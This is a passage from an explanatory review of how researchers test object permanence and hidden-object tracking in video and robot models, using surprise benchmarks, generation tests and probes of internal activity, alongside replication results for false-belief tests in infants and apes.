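| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | – | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

People first watched ten possible clips, which served a purpose similar to habituation, and then rated clips one at a time. Each human answer in the table is the majority view of three raters. The four prediction models had an easier task because they only had to pick the impossible clip from each pair.

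Even the small margins above 50% are doubtful. Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. On the main set of 506 pairs, the best of 12 independent runs of pure guessing would average about 53.6%. The held-out set is a fairer test because each model ran on it only once. V-JEPA 2 got 97 of the 172 held-out pairs right, and guessing would do at least as well roughly one time in 18.

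These models date from 2025 or earlier, but the November 2026 study that rebuilt IntPhys also found that every model it tested scored near chance on IntPhys 2. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), classifiers trained on models' internal activity did somewhat better, scoring about 55% to 68%.

One possible explanation is that models learn from the wrong kind of video. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2. Three comparison models scored 52% to 54%, including V-JEPA 2, which had trained on over 1.7 million hours of video.

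Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough, and suggest that models also need information about the child's own movements. This suggestion is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it. Because every model scored near chance, we also can't tell from the benchmark whether the model learned anything useful from the children's recordings. The result also depends on the evaluation settings, since V-JEPA 2 scored 52% in their study and 57.5% in the original one.

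### Where in the clip the error rises

Su and colleagues also plotted prediction error frame by frame. The curves for the possible and impossible clips in a pair were so similar that a little noise could change which had the higher average. Xu and Cai address this by measuring the error where the violation happens.

They first find the earliest frame in which the relevant object looks different in the two clips. From that frame on, they mark the pixels where the object's outlines differ. If a ball vanishes in the impossible clip, for example, the marked region is where it appears in the possible one. They then calculate the surprise score in three ways: over all predicted frames, over the whole image but only during the violation, and over the marked region during the violation.

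V-JEPA divides each image into a grid of 14 by 14 patches, so a small violation has little weight in the average. Suppose the violation covers 6 of the 196 patches, and the impossible clip's error there is 0.07 higher than the possible clip's. If its error is just 0.003 lower in each of the other 190 patches, the total is 6 × 0.07 − 190 × 0.003 = −0.15. The pair counts as wrong because the global score is negative, although the local score is positive. In one real pair, Xu and Cai found a local score of 0.069 and a global score of −0.017. In another, the global score was just above zero and the local score was −0.032, so the model got credit because of errors elsewhere in the image.

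For a fuller comparison, Xu and Cai used 150 pairs from the Physical Concepts dataset. They trained a V-JEPA model on BabyView, another collection of children's head-camera video, and tested it at training step 10,000 of 83,250.

| | Local score correct | Local score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Global score correct | 47 | 19 |
| Global score wrong | 24 | 60 |

The two scores disagree on 43 pairs, or 29%. The model was right on 71 pairs (47.3%) by the local score and 66 (44.0%) by the global score, both within the range that guessing would usually produce. Of the 43 disagreements, the model was right by the local score on 24 and by the global score on 19. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time. The table therefore shows that the choice of score can change the verdict on a pair, but not that local scoring detects knowledge that the global score misses.

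Agreement between the scores does not indicate ability either. It was about 89% before training, fell to 59%, and was back at 89% by the end of training, when accuracy on Physical Concepts was still near 50%.

Results from other models are more informative. On continuity, the model trained by Su and colleagues got about 80% of pairs right by the global score but only 54% by the local score, so most of its apparent success came from parts of the video outside the violation. A larger V-JEPA trained on internet video got about 68% by the global score and 73% by the local score, which is better evidence that it responded to the violation itself.

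Local scoring can still mislead. In one IntPhys pair, three models had a higher error in the marked region for the possible clip than for the impossible one. Xu and Cai suspect this happened because an object was moving there only in the possible clip. An empty background is easy to predict, so the error can fall when an object vanishes, even though a tester expects it to rise.

### Generating the hidden object's return

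Some video models can generate what happens after an object goes out of sight, which allows a different test. To pass, the model has to put the right object in the right place, so a tiny difference in error is no longer enough.

*Training Object Permanence in World Models* introduces a test of this kind called WROP. It has 150 types of scene, 90 for object permanence and 60 for solidity, with two questions for each. The model receives the first half of a five-second animation and a written prompt, and generates the second half. In one scene, a ball is under the front one of three identical cups on a turntable. The turntable rotates 180 degrees, and the model must show the ball under the cup now at the back. The video generator Seedance 2.5 rotated the turntable correctly but then revealed the ball under the cup at the front, which is the error the last-seen rule would produce. In the scene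 with three hidden balls, Gemini Omni Flash generated a fourth.

Twenty people compared clips from 14 models in pairs without knowing which model had made each clip. The researchers turned 361 of these judgments into ratings on the Elo scale used in chess, with an average of 1,500. Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3 tied for first place at 1,724. PWM-WROP, the researchers' own model, came third at 1,680. The 44-point gap means that people would prefer the higher-rated model in about 56% of comparisons, and the uncertainty ranges of the top four models overlap.

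These ratings do not measure how often a model keeps track of a hidden object. Raters also considered whether the clip matched the prompt and moved naturally, and a model could rank first among the 14 and still perform poorly. PWM-WROP had an advantage because it was trained on 1.5 million clips from the same 150 types of scene. Seven of the other models work by repainting the input clip, which makes it hard for them to show anything that happens after the clip ends.

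Human raters are slow, but the automatic alternatives have serious faults. Metrics that compare a clip with a reference video reward a model for copying the background, even if the hidden object never reappears. They also penalise a correct clip in which the object reappears slightly early. A vision-language model could judge the clips instead, but WROP notes that such models have trouble with object permanence themselves.

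*Memobench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores a harder task automatically. In its 360 reference clips, the camera turns away while something continues to change, such as powder pouring, and then turns back. A video model starts from the first frame and a prompt, and should show the object in its new state when the camera returns. For each frame after that point, an object detector looks for the target and, if it detects the target, gives a confidence between 0 and 1. The Object Reappearance Score is the sum of these confidences divided by the number of frames.

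The best of the ten models, HunyuanWorldPlay, scored 0.58. The detector could produce the same score by finding the object in every frame with moderate confidence, so 0.58 doesn't mean the model succeeded 58% of the time. The detector also doesn't check whether the object has changed as it should.

A model can score points by never hiding the object. LTX-Video came third with 0.33, but it barely moved the camera, so the target often stayed in view throughout. Chen and colleagues therefore advise reading this score alongside one for camera movement.

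Chen and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer yes-or-no questions about each generated video. People agreed with its answers 92.9% of the time on the reference videos, where objects behave normally. This agreement is not evidence that Gemini would notice when a generated object comes back in the wrong place.

### Checks for a new surprise test

The tester should first match the possible and impossible clips for motion. In a test where an object vanishes, the possible clip often contains a moving object, while the impossible clip shows an empty background. The tester should add the reverse scene, in which an object appears from nowhere, and report the two results separately. A model whose error simply rises with motion would score close to 0% on disappearances and 100% on appearances. The distinction matters for infants too, since the eighteen-month-olds in the pupil study reacted to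 unexpected disappearances but not to unexpected appearances.

A crude baseline can reveal other clues that distinguish possible clips from impossible ones. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) compares video models with a summary of each clip's colours and frame-to-frame changes. If such a summary can separate the two kinds of clip, the clips need rebuilding. Any editing should also leave the same traces in the possible and impossible versions, which the original IntPhys did not ensure.

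The tester should mark the time and place of the violation before calculating any scores, then publish the table of agreements and disagreements as well as the two accuracies. It also helps to score a region of the same size elsewhere in the image, where the two clips are identical. If the surprise score is just as high there, the model is not responding specifically to the violation.

Each principle needs enough test pairs to rule out guessing. With 30 pairs and a 50% chance of guessing each one correctly, a model must get at least 20 right. The drawbridge test depends on both object permanence and solidity, and a version with a transparent screen can separate them. If a model shows no surprise when the screen passes through a box in plain view, it has a problem with solidity, so its failure with the opaque screen is little evidence about object permanence.

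## Reading hidden objects from a model's internal activity

A surprise score is a single number, and errors far from the hidden object can make it come out right or wrong. A tester with access to the model can look for the object directly in its internal activity, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. Testers usually do this with a probe, often a small classifier trained to predict a fact from those numbers, such as which cup covers the block.

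Probing studies can support three easily confused conclusions. The block's position is decodable if a probe can predict it from activity somewhere in the robot's network. It is carried forward if the part of the network that predicts the next frames or chooses movements still encodes it after the cups have closed. The robot uses it if changing the position encoded in the network changes which cup the robot lifts.

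### What a successful probe leaves open

A robot that receives the last minute of video has all the information needed to work out where the block is, so a powerful probe could learn to do the tracking itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) argues more generally that if a network's activity preserves its whole input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

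"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" proposes control tasks as a check on probes. The paper's probes read the part of speech of each word from the activity of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary has a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

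| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes did equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 units was also good at memorising, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. For the cup test, a tester could randomly label each table texture "left", "middle" or "right" and see whether the probe can predict the label in new clips with the same textures.

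*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the network really encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives a reason for caution, because it found that accuracy on a control task depends on the network as well as the probe. This accuracy fell substantially when the researchers replaced the trained language model with a random one.

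A second check is to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) points out that a large recurrent network with random weights will very probably respond to each input history with a distinct pattern of activity. Past inputs can then be recovered from the network's activity even though it has learned nothing.

In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) compared recurrent networks before and after training on a simulated version of an experiment with mice. In the experiment, an odour signals a coming reward, but on 10% of trials the reward never arrives, so the network can't observe whether a reward is still coming. A linear readout of the networks' activity explained 67% of the variance in the exact Bayesian belief after training and 41% before.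 Untrained networks with well-chosen random weights also gave good readouts of the belief.

Changes in activity over time distinguished trained networks from untrained ones more clearly. The exact belief takes longer to settle after an odour than after a reward, and the activity of every trained network showed the same pattern, while that of the untrained networks did not. Hennig and colleagues also found that a network with only two units could predict reward accurately, although the belief, which covered 25 possible states, was much harder to decode from its activity. A probe can therefore fail to recover the belief from a network that performs well.

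A trained network may encode facts that play no part in its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some models only on sentences with past-tense main verbs, so tense could not help. In one type of network, a probe could still identify the tense of new sentences about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was the same when the training sentences had mixed tenses. Much of the information came from word representations inherited from earlier training. When the models started with random representations instead, accuracy fell to about 61%. Vision-language-action models also inherit a pretrained network, so a probe may find object positions in them that play no part in controlling the arm.

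Negative results can understate what a model represents. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point in the network. The property may still be present in another layer or in a more complicated form.

### Recurrent agents and the exact belief

If an agent has something like a belief state, a probe should find uncertainty as well as positions. Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, trained networks to predict future observations in simulated rooms and mazes. They then trained separate probes and kept the probes' learning signal from reaching the networks, so the probes could not put the information there. In a small grid room, where the agent saw only the squares around it, the probe's prediction of the agent's position was spread widely at first. At step 32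 the agent saw the top wall, and the prediction narrowed to three neighbouring positions. About 20 steps later, the prediction became certain.

This suggests that the network kept the evidence needed for a good belief. It doesn't suggest that the network represented probabilities, because a well-trained probe will spread its predictions over several positions whenever the network's activity doesn't determine the object's position.

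Lambrechts and colleagues compared agents' memories with the correct belief. Their main environment was a T-shaped maze. At the start, the agent sees whether a treasure lies up or down at the far junction, and it must remember this while it walks along the corridor. For this maze, they calculated the exact belief with Bayes' rule. In a second environment, the agent is on a mountain and receives only a noisy measure of its altitude. Exact calculation was impractical there, so they approximated the belief with a large set of sample positions.

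They measured the match between memory and belief by mutual information, the amount that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For a memory m and a belief b, it is the average of

log₂ [ p(m, b) / (p(m) p(b)) ]

in bits. It is 0 if the two are unrelated, and 1 if the memory settles one fair coin toss and nothing else.

The probabilities in this formula are unknown, so Lambrechts and colleagues trained another network, T, to estimate the result. T gives a score to each pair of a memory and a belief. Some pairs come from the same moment, and others combine a memory with a belief from a different moment. Training adjusts T to make the following quantity as large as possible:

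(average of T over true pairs) − log (average of e^T over mixed pairs)

Apart from sampling error, this quantity can't exceed the true mutual information, so the highest value that training finds is a cautious estimate.

In a maze with a corridor of length 50, there are 102 possible states before the agent leaves the junction, and an optimal agent visits them equally often. The mutual information between memory and belief can therefore be at most log₂ 102, or 6.67 bits. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits, and no agent with less than 5 bits achieved the maximum return (the total reward, with later rewards counting for less). Across networks and stages of training, mutual information and return had a correlation of 0.82. In the other four environments, which included a longer maze and a maze with random movements, the correlation was between 0.53 and 0.60.

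A high total doesn't show that the agent remembers the treasure, because 5.67 of the 6.67 bits concern the agent's position in the maze and only one concerns the treasure. An agent that tracked its position but forgot the treasure could score above 5 bits and still turn the wrong way half the time. A tester should therefore measure the information about the hidden object separately.

The correlation with return also has another possible explanation. A poor agent that keeps bumping into walls visits fewer states, so its belief varies less, which limits the mutual information between its memory and its belief. Lambrechts and colleagues partly rule this out by showing that mutual information also rose during training when measured on histories from other policies, including one that moved at random.

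Lambrechts and colleagues then added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward. The memory lost information about these variables during training, but with four of them in the maze, it still contained more information about them than about the relevant variables, because there was more to know. The raw number of bits is therefore a poor guide to what an agent has learned to track, and changes during training are more informative. They did not alter any agent's memory, so their results do not establish that the agents acted on the information.

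### Hiding a ball from V-JEPA 2

Xie and Alanwar tested whether information about a hidden object is carried forward in V-JEPA 2, whose encoder represents video and whose predictor fills in missing parts of that representation. They froze both, meaning that they left the trained weights unchanged, and followed these steps:

1. Draw two clips of a ball moving along a row. They are identical up to a certain frame. After that, the ball continues in one and has vanished in the other, and the clips differ only in the band along which the ball travels.
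2. Remove that band from the chosen frame onward and give the rest to the encoder. The input is now the same for both clips.
3. Let the predictor fill in the representation of the missing band.
4. Encode the two complete clips and check which one the prediction is closer to at the ball's expected position.

The last step is a forced choice between "present" and "absent" for every 0.27 seconds of video. Xie and Alanwar report the share of 60 scenes in which the choice was "present", which is not a probability that the model assigns.

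A model with no memory would not score 0.5 on this test, because it would probably fill the band with background, which is closer to the clip without the ball. It could also have a bias towards "present". The never-shown control measures both tendencies by hiding the same band in a scene that never contained a ball. Another useful comparison is a copy of the encoder's last view of the ball. The table gives results for ViT-H, the middle of three model sizes.

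| Share of scenes read as "present" | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Moving ball, never shown | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Moving ball, copy of last view | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Stationary ball | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Stationary ball, never shown | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Stationary ball, copy of last view | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

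For the moving ball, the share fell from 0.92 to 0.00 within 0.27 seconds, the largest drop of the three model sizes. It fell from 0.58 to 0.00 for the smaller model and from 0.98 to 0.17 for the larger one, so making the model bigger did not solve the problem. ViT-H did better with a stationary ball but was still mostly worse than the copy.

A forced choice can exaggerate a small change, so Xie and Alanwar also calculated a signed distance:

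e = (distance from prediction to "absent" − distance from prediction to "present") / (distance between "present" and "absent")

If the prediction is 21 units from "absent" and 20 from "present", and those two are 10 units apart, e is 0.1. A positive value means the prediction is closer to the clip with the ball. For ViT-H and the moving ball, e went from +0.014 to −0.030 as the share fell from 0.92 to 0.00. In the never-shown control, e was −0.094 at the second point, so the moving-ball prediction had crossed the midpoint but still contained a trace of the ball. By another measure, the trace at 0.53 seconds was about 40% as strong as in the copy of the last view.

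A linear probe on the encoder's activity detected the ball with an accuracy of 1.00, even when the ball had a radius of only four pixels, so the encoder did not cause the failure. In other clips, an opaque box closed over the ball and moved away with it. A probe on the encoder's activity at the box detected whether the ball was inside with an accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00 over the next 3.5 seconds. However, the encoder processes the whole clip at once, including the frames before the box closed, so this result shows only that the information can be decoded within one clip. It does not show that the encoder would remember the ball after those frames had left its input.

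When Xie and Alanwar applied the encoder's own probe to the predictor's output, the probe found the ball in only 2% of scenes after the box had been closed for half a second, and in none after longer delays. Yet a new probe trained on the predictor's output distinguished these scenes from the controls almost perfectly, a result that would have made the predictor look excellent if reported alone. So the output did depend on what had happened to the ball, but it lacked the pattern the encoder uses to represent a ball in that place.

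Xie and Alanwar's results with Cosmos, a model that predicts video piece by piece, show why the box tests needed a second control, in which the ball leaves the frame just as the box closes. In 90% of 30 scenes, after a moving box had hidden a ball for about a second, Cosmos gave more support to a ball in the opened box than it did when the box had never held one. When the comparison was with clips in which the ball had left the frame, the figure was only 53%. Cosmos seems to have predicted a ball somewhere in the scene, not specifically in the box. With a stationary box, it passed both comparisons.

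### The answer depends on the mask

V-JEPA 2 learned by filling in masked blocks that covered about 90% of every frame in a clip. Xie and Alanwar's main test masks only a narrow band, and only after a certain moment, so the predictor may have failed because this kind of masking was unfamiliar.

Xie and Alanwar therefore tried a mask closer to the original training, which hid the block ahead of the ball in every frame and a random 90% of the surrounding image. With this mask, the result for ViT-H was "present" in at least 87% of scenes for 1.1 seconds, while the never-shown control fell to 2% after the first step. The other two model sizes still failed almost immediately. Xie and Alanwar hypothesize that when most of the frame is visible, the predictor may fill the gap from the adjacent background instead of from earlier frames.

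A tester should report results with both masks, because neither is clearly right for judging a robot. A camera usually sees most of the table, as in the main test, but the sparse mask is fairer to a predictor that trained with so little in view. Xie and Alanwar's finding is also limited to simple rendered scenes with one ball, one speed and plain boxes. They did not run the main test on real video of objects going out of sight.

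### Better benchmark scores without the belief

Xie and Alanwar easily repaired the failure, at least in the scenes used for training, by training only the predictor for 3,000 steps on rendered clips of balls going into boxes. For a ball inside a moving box, the share of "present" choices after half a second rose from 0.05 to 1.00, while both controls stayed at 0.00. The perfect score is unsurprising because the training and test clips came from the same program. With backgrounds from natural video, the share was 0.85 to 0.97.

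The predictor had learned a strong assumption that hidden balls persist, but had not learned to revise it. In Xie and Alanwar's test with the hidden band, the last frames showed that the ball had gone. The trained predictor still mostly favoured "present" for the first 1.6 seconds of the gap, whereas a proper belief update would have used those frames.

The same training raised ViT-H's score on the original IntPhys benchmark from 84.2% to 93.3%. This gain may not have come from tracking hidden objects. Xie and Alanwar also trained predictors on versions of the clips designed to teach less about hidden objects. The predictor never had to fill in the contents of a box in these versions. In one version nothing moved, and in another every object jumped to a random position in each frame.

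| Training of ViT-H's predictor | Ball in a closed box | Moving ball after 1.07 s | IntPhys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | at most 0.17 | 0.03 | 84.2% |
| Boxes | 1.00 | – | 93.3% |
| Moving objects, no box training | at most 0.30 | 0.88 | 94.3% |
| Stationary objects | at most 0.30 | 0.18 | 93.8% |
| Objects in random positions | at most 0.30 | 0.58 | 88.7% |

Training without boxes raised the benchmark score as much as training with them, although the predictors trained without boxes still mostly failed to keep a ball in a closed box. Even training on clips with randomly jumping objects added 4.5 points, so part of the gain probably came from training on rendered images. The ranking also changed when Xie and Alanwar calculated the benchmark score differently, and training with boxes did not improve the score on IntPhys 2.

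Xie and Alanwar trained a model on videos of real hands closing over a digitally added coin. On eight unseen clips, the model correctly distinguished a hand that still held the coin from one that had never held it. In the three clips that allowed the comparison, it also distinguished a hand that still held the coin from one that closed after the coin had gone. But its IntPhys score fell to about 30%, well below chance.

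These models' benchmark scores and beliefs could move in opposite directions, so a developer who reports a higher score as progress on object permanence needs a control model given similar training without hidden objects. The internal test should also use scenes from a different source, because a model can learn patterns specific to one rendering program.

### From a record to an action

V-JEPA 2 did not control anything in these tests, and Xie and Alanwar did not test V-JEPA 2-AC, a related model for robot planning. It therefore remains open whether the missing ball would make a planner perform worse or whether the planner could use the remaining trace.

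Robot policies can encode information that has little influence on their actions. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) show this clearly in *Encoded but Not in Control*, although for instructions rather than hidden objects. They changed an instruction so that it named a different visible object in a familiar scene. In simulation, four policies went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and for the newly named one in at most 13%. In the two policies they probed, a linear probe identified the named object almost perfectly from the activity at the words of the instruction. Those words included the object's name, so the high accuracy is unsurprising, but it rules out the explanation that the name had been lost from that activity.

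*SimpleMemVLA* (2026) gives a robot policy recent video directly, without compressing it into a separate memory. The policy succeeded in 96% of episodes on RoboMME's hidden-cube tasks, compared with 53% for MemER. In a causal test of memory, the researchers removed or replaced only the earlier frames that contained the evidence, keeping the current image, instruction and arm position the same. This redirected the policy's output in every set of tasks they tried.

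The policy therefore depends on what it saw earlier. But the researchers edited its input, so the test can't identify an internal record of the object's position. A policy may not need such a record if it can access the old frames at every decision.

The agents in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) had no vision, yet reached their goals 95% of the time in unfamiliar environments. After one agent completed a route, the researchers copied its memory into a second agent, which then navigated between the same two places, in both directions, much better than it did without the copied memory. The second agent also skipped detours that the first had made, which a stored list of moves would not explain. The researchers could also decode a map of the open space from the agents' memories. But they copied the whole memory, so the result does not show that the decoded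 map was the part that guided the second agent.

With the three cups, a tester could make a narrower change. The tester would first use a probe to find the activity that distinguishes "left" from "middle" after the cups have closed, then copy that activity from a trial with the block in the middle into a trial with the block on the left. If the robot uses the record, its arm should now go to the middle cup. As controls, the tester could copy the activity from another trial with the block on the left, like the same-fact swap in the robot memory tests, or make a random change of equal size.

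## What false-belief tests have shown in infants and apes

Psychologists first ran false-belief tests, like the one with Ana and the cups, by asking children questions, and later designed versions for infants and apes. Some of the best-known versions have replicated poorly, so a tester should check how well a design has replicated before copying it.

### The standard task

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the original false-belief task in 1983. A character puts an object in one place and leaves, someone moves it, and the child says where the character will look for it. In the Sally-Anne version from 1985, a doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. Anne then moves it to a box, and the correct answer is that Sally will look in the basket. The experimenter also asks where the marble is now and where it was at the start, to identify children who have lost track of the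 story.

Children begin to pass false-belief tasks between the ages of three and five, according to Kaltefleiter, Schuwerk and colleagues in *Evidence for goal- and mixed evidence for false belief-based action prediction*. Some psychologists think younger children understand false beliefs but can't resist naming the object's real location. Removing the object avoids that problem. Kaltefleiter and colleagues used a story in which Lilli moves an apple from a bucket to a basket and goes out to play, and her brother then takes the apple away. Of 111 three-year-olds, 68% correctly pointed to the basket, where guessing would give 50%. But the basket is also where the apple was just before the brother took it, so a child could pass without thinking about Lilli's belief.

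### Three designs without questions

In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon tested 15-month-olds, using looking time as a measure of surprise. The infants watched an actor search for an object that had moved without her seeing it. They looked longer when she searched in its new location than when she searched where she should have believed it was (described in Buttelmann, Buttelmann et al., 2017, *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*).

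Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra instead measured anticipatory looking in 2007. People often look where they expect something to happen, so an infant's gaze may reveal what it expects. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*. A woman sits behind a panel with two windows, each above a box. In two practice trials, she watches a puppet put a ball in one of the boxes. The windows then light up, a sound plays, and she reaches through the window above the ball.

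The test has two versions. In the seen-move version, the puppet puts the ball in the left box and moves it to the right one while the woman watches. She turns away, and the puppet takes the ball out of the scene. In the missed-move version, she turns away before the puppet moves the ball to the right, and again it leaves with the ball. When she turns back, she should expect to find the ball on the right in the first version and on the left in the second. The two versions together rule out some simple rules but not others:

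| What guides the infant's gaze | Seen move | Missed move |
|---|---|---|
| The woman's belief | Correct | Correct |
| The ball's last location | Correct | Wrong |
| The ball's first location | Wrong | Correct |
| The place where the woman last saw the ball | Correct | Correct |

The original analysis included 20 two-year-olds, ten for each version, and most looked first at the correct window.

The third design measures helping. David Buttelmann, Malinda Carpenter and Michael Tomasello tested infants of 16 and 18 months in 2009. An adult put a toy in a box, and an assistant later moved it to another box. The adult then struggled to open the first box, which was now empty. If he had missed the move, most infants fetched the toy from the other box, but if he had watched it, they more often helped him open the empty box. The infants apparently understood that he wanted the toy if he had missed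 the move, and that he wanted to open the box for some other reason if he had watched it.

In this design, the infant responds only after the adult has started to make a mistake. Knudsen and Liszkowski (2012) therefore ask whether infants would also step in beforehand, which requires predicting the mistake, not just explaining it.

### What happened when others repeated them

Kampis and colleagues, including two researchers from the original study, repeated the anticipatory-looking study with the original videos and 160 two-year-olds in Copenhagen and Budapest. After excluding 70 children, mostly for inattention, they checked the second practice trial, where the woman knew where the ball was. Only 49 of the remaining 90 looked first to the correct side. Of those 49, 22 looked to the correct side in the false-belief test. Both results are about what guessing would give.

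In the original study, 20 of 31 infants passed the practice check. If all 31 had been guessing, at least 20 would have passed about 7% of the time, so some infants who passed may not have been predicting anything. Kampis and colleagues conclude that the original result should no longer count as evidence that two-year-olds attribute false beliefs. They also say their own result is not evidence that two-year-olds can't attribute them, because the videos did not reliably elicit even simple predictions.

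Adults can fail such tests too. Kampis and colleagues cite a study in which adults' eye movements correctly anticipated where a person would search when the object left the scene, but not when it stayed in the other box. Adults can surely work out where the person would search, so their eye movements must not have reflected what they knew.

Kaltefleiter and colleagues tried to get a more reliable measure by giving each child 12 false-belief trials instead of one. In their animations, an animal looks for a mouse that has run through a forked tunnel into one of two boxes. They tested children from a group of 185 at up to three ages. The scores below combine where the children looked first and where they looked longer. Guessing would give 50%.

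| Age | Practice trials | Seen move | Missed move | Both false-belief versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 months | 71% | 60% | 42% | 51% |
| 36 months | 69% | 57% | 43% | 50% |
| 52 months | 70% | 55% | 45% | 50% |

At every age, the children scored above chance when the animal had seen the mouse move and below chance when it had not. A weak tendency to look at the mouse's last location would produce this pattern, and would also make the combined scores look like guessing. The version in which the animal misses the move also demands more memory, but forgetting alone should bring scores no lower than 50%. An earlier study with the same animations found a combined score of 54% in small groups of three- and four-year-olds.

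*Action Anticipation Based on an Agent's Epistemic State in Toddlers and Adults*, the published plan for a large collaborative study by Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, cites a survey of 65 published and unpublished studies. Failed and partial replications outnumbered successful ones, whichever method the researchers used. Kaltefleiter and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which looking-time studies gave better results than anticipatory looking or interactive tasks, but positive findings came mainly from early studies with small samples. They add that infants' scores on different nonverbal tests often do not correlate, though they should if the tests all measured an understanding of false belief.

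### ManyBabies 2

The collaborative study belongs to ManyBabies 2, a project that brings together researchers who reported the original findings and researchers who failed to replicate them. Schuwerk and colleagues released the results in 2025, and *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) includes the full manuscript. (Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs to others.) The study tested whether people's anticipatory looks differ between a knowledgeable agent and an ignorant one. It did not test false belief, which the team planned to study later if this first step worked.

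In the animations, a bear chases a mouse through a forked tunnel with a box at each exit. The mouse hides in one box, then moves to the other. In the knowledge condition, the bear watches the mouse enter each box. In the ignorance condition, the bear sees the mouse enter the tunnel but leaves before the mouse comes out, and returns once the mouse is in the second box. The bear then enters the tunnel, and an eye-tracker records for four seconds which exit the participant watches.

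The final sample was 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. The percentages below are for looks towards the exit beside the mouse, and were calculated from the coefficients of the study's statistical models.

| | Bear knows | Bear is ignorant |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, share of looking time | 58% | 38% |
| Adults, first look | 62% | 40% |
| Toddlers, share of looking time | 56% | 66% |
| Toddlers, first look | 57% | 69% |

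The adults clearly distinguished the two conditions. The toddlers' looking times also differed between conditions, but in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The evidence for a difference in their first looks was weak.

Toddlers may not yet use what another agent has seen to predict what it will do. They may simply look towards the mouse. That would explain why they favoured the mouse's exit in both conditions, but not why they favoured it more when the bear was ignorant.

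The other reading is that toddlers can do this but the test obscured it. While the mouse changed boxes in front of the watching bear, adults looked back and forth between the animals about 2.9 times on average, and toddlers 1.2 times. Toddlers who kept their eyes on the mouse could have missed that the bear was watching. They may also have been bored in the knowledge condition, which resembled the four practice trials before it. Schuwerk and colleagues also suggest that toddlers expected the mouse to signal its hiding place so that the game could go on, though they have no direct evidence for this.

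The data do not settle which reading is right. The team had said in its plan that a negative result would not be conclusive, because it had designed the ignorance condition to match later false-belief tests rather than to be as simple as possible. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), a review of a decade of ManyBabies projects, concludes that infant research methods have limitations that larger samples alone cannot resolve.

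The adults' result is also odd, because a bear that doesn't know where the mouse is should be equally likely to take either exit, yet adults mostly watched the wrong one. They may have assumed that an ignorant agent will make a mistake. In a test with two hiding places, this assumption leads to the same prediction as attributing a false belief.

### Apes that anticipate, help and point

Early studies found no reliable evidence that great apes pass false-belief tests, although apes do keep track of what others can see. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues tried anticipatory looking, using videos made to interest apes (Bugnyar, 2017, *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*). In one video, a person in a gorilla suit hits a man and hides in one of two haystacks. The gorilla moves to the other haystack, either before or after the man leaves, and then runs off while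 he is away. When the man returns to search, the apes' first looks show where they expect him to go.

Of about 40 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans tested, about a quarter looked at neither hiding place. Most of the 29 in the analysis looked first where the man would have believed the gorilla was. Bugnyar considers the result important, but notes that an ape could have used the rule that agents search for things where they last saw them.

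Buttelmann and colleagues gave 34 apes a version of the infant helping task. The apes first learned to unlock two boxes for a person. In the test, a man put an object in one box, and an assistant moved it to the other and locked both. The man either watched the move or was out of the room. He then tugged at the empty box, and the ape could unlock either one. Apes touched the lock of the box with the object first in 76.5% of trials when the man had missed the move and 53.1% when he had watched it, a statistically significant difference.

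The second figure is at chance, so the apes did not share the infants' tendency to help the informed adult open the empty box. Buttelmann and colleagues also note that the apes may have understood only that the man did not know where the object was, not that he had a false belief about it. A simpler explanation is that the assistant's behaviour may have drawn the apes' attention to the box where she put the object. When the man was out of the room, she acted "sneakily" and kept glancing at the door as she moved it, but she did not do this when he was watching.

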